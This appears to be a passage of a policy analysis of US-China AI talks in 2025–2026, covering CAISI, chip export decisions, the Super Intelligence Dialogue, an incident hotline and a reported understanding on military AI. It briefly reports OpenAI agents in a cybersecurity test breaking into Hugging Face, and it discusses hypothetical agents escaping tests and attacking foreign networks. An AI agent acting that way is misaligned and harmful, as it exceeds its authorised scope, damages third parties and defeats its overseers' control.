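The plan gives most of the testing work to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

The change to the American institute went somewhat beyond its name. It kept its voluntary role, with no power to license models or block their release, and continued testing for cyber and weapons risks. But the plan also required it to assess Chinese models for backdoors and malign foreign influence, and to study how closely their answers followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. A separate instruction required its parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance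 on AI risk.

It is sensible to examine Chinese models, given how many businesses and researchers can download them. But the assignment makes CAISI an awkward partner for China. Asia Society considers CAISI the government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models, and so essential to any serious talks, but also notes that this expertise ties it to sometimes politicised judgements of Chinese companies.

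Meanwhile, China was documenting many of the same risks. In September 2025 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Asia Society describes as covering cyberattacks, misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The framework is relevant to the disagreement between Sullivan and Remler over whether China cared about extreme AI risk in 2024, although writing a framework is easier than enforcing it, and official views may have changed after Geneva. Still, by late 2025 a Chinese delegation would have found it hard to dismiss loss of control as too academic to discuss.

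### Whether the American position helped Beijing

The administration never set out its argument against governing AI jointly with China in one place, but its positions together form one. In its view, international bodies tend to produce rules that slow down the leader, the United States, and Chinese companies try to bend those rules towards surveillance. And if the country with the largest ecosystem sets the standards anyway, selling American technology is a surer way to shape them than negotiating a text. Supporters saw this approach as a virtue. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* concluded that beating China was the administration's top priority and that the freedom to innovate and invest was the key to doing so.

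Critics answered that other countries would still write rules, and that China would take part while the United States either stayed out or only obstructed. Tech Policy Press's *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* called the administration's attitude to governance bodies inconsistent and arguably hostile, and asked what position Americans would be in if China got its way.

On 26 July, three days after the American plan came out, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, as Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* recounts. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, China called for a consensus-based system anchored in the UN, with global coordination on testing for risks, responding to incidents and transparency. It also promised respect for national sovereignty and help for countries with less access to AI. Just Security points out that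 the Chinese plan does not mention the United States or any other country, while the American one names China as an adversary.

China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, and China launched it in July 2026.

China's ambition to shape AI governance predates Trump's second term, which weakens the strongest version of the critics' case. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the Woodside summit, and asked for the UN to take the leading role when its officials met Biden's in Geneva. Trump did make this ambition easier to pursue, because when the American government refuses to sign even a mild declaration, China looks like the more cooperative power while giving up little.

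It is harder to say whether Beijing gained real influence. The countries that signed in Paris endorsed a French text, and many kept working with the United States on testing. A new organisation in Shanghai matters only if governments adopt its standards or bring their disputes to it. After the meetings of summer 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* still described an alternative Chinese structure for AI governance as an ambition, and noted that the UN's forum on AI was moving ahead. The critics have good evidence that the United States gave China an opening, but so far much less evidence that China has used it to gain authority over how anyone builds AI.

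### Busan and the chip sales

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. AI came up in some form, as a field with good prospects for cooperation according to Fudan University. The emphasis was on cooperation, as in China's account of Woodside two years earlier. The Fudan scholars mention no discussion of AI's risks and no plan to resume talks. They present Busan as proof that the channel could be revived, which is fair, but the two governments didn't revive it for another six months.

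The administration was far more active on chips, but less consistent. In April it stopped sales to China of the H20, a processor that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, the same month the Action Plan called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent.

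In October, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published the conclusions of an unofficial US-China dialogue on the digital economy. Participants found that Trump had generally continued Biden's policies, including limits on a subset of AI chips. That finding became harder to defend after the H200 decision. Biden's officials had told China that technology protection was not negotiable. Trump showed that he would negotiate over it, at least for individual products, but the terms he announced concerned revenue and approved buyers, and he did not ask China for any commitment on AI safety in return.

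## The Trump administration reopens talks, 2026

In May 2026 Trump travelled to Beijing for the first of three meetings with Xi that year, and the two presidents agreed to resume government talks on AI. China announced the agreement first. On 19 May, after Trump had left, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed it in response to a reporter's question about AI at the ministry's daily briefing. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that Guo spoke of developing AI and improving its governance. The report gives no date for the talks and does not mention safety.

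The White House had still not formally announced the dialogue, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out. Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed it only on television. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. He said it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", but added that he wanted some. Bessent was more definite on CNBC, saying that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models.

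### Why the administration changed course

Bessent's interview is the closest thing to an official explanation. He began with how quickly American models were improving, citing a "step function jump" with Anthropic's Mythos and predicting similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. Keeping such models away from terrorists and criminals is an easier aim for rivals to share than most, because neither government gains if a criminal group has the best AI, even though each may want it for its own forces.

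Trump and Bessent also stressed that the United States was well ahead of China. They still wanted to win the AI race, but seem to have decided that the United States could hold talks without much risk because it was ahead.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in came two months after Trump and Xi reached their agreement, but it may explain why the agenda moved from best practices in May to incidents in September. By then, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a report on the planned talks, gave out-of-control agents as an example of the risks that a US-China hotline was meant to address.

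Improved trade relations explain how the talks became possible better than why anyone wanted them. During 2026 the two governments set up a Board of Trade, worked on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction, and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their leaders and negotiators were therefore meeting every few months, and adding AI to the agenda took little extra effort.

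### The Treasury takes over

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, but Bessent's Treasury now leads it. China made a similar change. A Foreign Ministry official led its side in Geneva, while Bessent's counterpart in 2026 is He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles the trade talks.

Bessent and He met in New York shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. Their teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the discussions the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out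 the earlier talks in Geneva.

On 21 September Bessent went further, saying the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI security incidents. He told CNBC that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI's risks, as Phoenix TV reported in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

Having the Treasury in charge has advantages. Bessent regularly negotiates with He Lifeng and travels to the summits, so a cabinet member can now raise AI with Beijing several times a year. The Geneva channel had no comparable official and met only once, six months after the Woodside summit.

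Asia Society complained that generalists ran the Geneva channel without support from technical bodies, and a finance ministry is no closer to the technology than a foreign ministry. The experts at CAISI work for the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. Bessent had publicly described his department's differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those controls, then played them down in November.

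### The Washington agreement

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange would take place by November, and the two countries would set up a channel for SI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main passages.

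"Super intelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's official reports do not use it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same dialogue and incident channel but calls the subject artificial intelligence throughout.

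Apart from the name, the two accounts match more closely than the Woodside readouts did. Both mention risks as well as benefits, whereas in 2023 only the American readout mentioned risks. The only other difference is that the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Xinhua promised it in November.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, immediately set a limit on the dialogue. In a post, he supported diplomacy on the subject but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

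Many in Beijing want exactly that. On 2 October the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a list of what the November talks should cover, based partly on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. One item was to place AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. The other two were more practical: a shared way of classifying AI risks, and rules for reporting incidents. A person on the Chinese side told the account that the two governments had left specific problems for November because time was so short in September.

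### What the incident channel has to settle

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and started breaking into computers in China, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might think it was deliberate. A quick message from Washington through the channel could stop them from retaliating. Bessent has similarly described the aim as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

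Before that message can arrive, the company running the test must notice the escape and tell its government. Officials must decide the incident is serious enough to report, then send the warning to someone in Beijing with the authority to act on it. The Chinese government must then believe it. The published agreement does not cover any of these steps.

The most obvious gap is the threshold, since the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the kinds of notification each side would give are also unclear. The American proposal in New York was about incidents that affect national security, while Yuyuan Tantian wrote about models that escape or run out of control. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits Yuyuan Tantian's description, but an American official could reasonably say that an attack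 on a private company's platform does not affect national security.

Yuyuan Tantian also asked how soon a government would have to report an incident, what information it would have to share, and what should happen if it failed to report. The last question will be the hardest to settle, because a government will be tempted to stay silent. Reporting an incident means admitting that one of its companies lost control of a system, and may reveal a weakness that others can exploit. The published terms include no penalty for failing to report and no way for the other side to find out.

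The published accounts also do not say which agency would answer the line in either capital, or whether technical experts would be on duty. Washington could pass on an AI company's warning only if the company shared it, and Bessent said in May that everything the leading AI companies were doing with the government was voluntary.

The evidence so far does not show that the channel works as an alert system, but it still has some value. Two governments can agree to have a line before they agree on when to use it, and officials are better off knowing whom to call.

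### Testing models before release

Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the SI Dialogue would discuss on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology.

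This goes a little beyond what the Americans offered in Geneva, where they wanted to compare definitions of risk and ruled out joint research. An exchange on testing methods could cover how a laboratory checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or how it decides that a model is safe to release. It could leave out the test questions and the results for particular models. Singer made a similar distinction in advice on red teams.

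An exchange of best practices also doesn't require developers to do anything. Two weeks after the speech, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would mean discussing regulation, which the Trump administration has so far refused to do with anyone abroad.

### Shenzhen and the missing session

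Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for an hour and also covered trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought at least minimum guardrails were a good idea, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, which is more than Trump's remarks support.

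China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

It is doubtful whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session. Bessent had suggested one in September, when he spoke of senior officials meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a separate session, and neither government appears to have announced one since. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as planned for that month.

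The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Yonhap had read the White House's wording that way in September, and Bessent said before the trip that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If so, the exchange took only part of an hour, too little time to compare testing methods or write rules for an alert system. Officials may also have met privately. Either way, by early December the public had seen no readout of an SI Dialogue session and no answers to the questions left over from September.

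### The reported understanding on military AI

Discussing Shenzhen on CNBC the next day, Bessent said an agreement between Trump and Xi requires people to be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and bars AI from acting on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip.

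If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also cover conventional strikes, where both armies have more immediate uses for AI. But Bessent described it in two ways. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target or software that assigns air defences, while a rule about "major military actions" might cover only the order to start an operation, which no government is likely to hand to a machine. Requiring a person to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring a person to be in control, because someone who approves a computer's recommendation without time to check it is still involved.

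China has not confirmed either version. The Xinhua report does not mention an agreement on military AI. Xi's sentence in it is about AI in general, and he had said much the same at the White House in September. China's first readout after Lima had also left out military AI, but a fuller one followed within hours. Nine days after Shenzhen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

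That day, the presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Bessent cited no such document for military AI. The safest reading is that the subject came up and Xi said something Bessent took for agreement, but the two governments have no common text. Even the parallel announcements that MacCarthy and Schonander recommended after Lima have not happened, since only one government has announced anything so far.

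### Rejecting guardrails while discussing them

Throughout these months Trump attacked the idea of governing AI internationally. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before appearing with Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

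Kratsios's distinction between dialogue and governance makes much of this policy consistent. A hotline or an exchange of views does not restrict what American companies may build, so a government can reject a global AI regulator and still want to know when a Chinese model has escaped its developer's control.

Trump's claim that China shared his hands-off position is much harder to defend. Xi spoke that same day about keeping AI "under human control", and China had launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries. Roytburg argues that Beijing can use the contrast to pose as the responsible power. Trump's remarks also leave Chinese negotiators unsure how much Bessent can deliver, because an exchange on testing models before release will eventually raise the question of what happens when a model fails.

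### The case for talks and the case for caution

Two heads of American AI companies argued for talks at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that countries start with small commitments they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and then build a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The Washington agreement starts with something like the alert system that Amodei put last, and it doesn't include verification.

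That summer's events also strengthened Sullivan's argument that neither country could safely race ahead without talking to the other, because an agent that breaks out of a test can reach a foreign network as easily as a domestic one.

Sceptics can point to the competition between the two countries, and some of Bessent's own remarks support them. In November he warned against illusions about the countries' differences. He also said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence against them was for American laboratories to keep their lead. On that view, talks are useful only as long as they do not slow American companies down or teach Chinese ones anything. Roytburg objects that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Amodei and Altman want. Vance had made a similar point in Paris.

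Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company used an open model from China to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its attempts to use them.

### Whether chip controls belong on the table

Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Chinese officials made the same argument in Geneva, saying that the United States cannot ask for cooperation on AI while trying to hold back China's AI industry.

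In response, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Until then, a Chinese laboratory that could not import Nvidia's best processors could rent time on them in another country. Bessent said the day after the summit that this remote access "has been curtailed", AsiaOne reported.

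Xi nonetheless met Trump as planned and asked for more coordination on AI safety. This is the best evidence so far for the American position, held since Biden, that the two subjects can be kept separate. The evidence is limited, because Washington has not publicly asked China for a major concession. If Washington wanted Chinese laboratories to delay a release or open their models to inspection, Beijing would very probably ask for chips in return.

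Chips may also be worth less to Beijing than they were in 2024, when the idea of trading them for safety commitments failed. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while the country built up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If he is right about the orders, offering more H200s would win few concessions.

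Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that runs out on 10 January.
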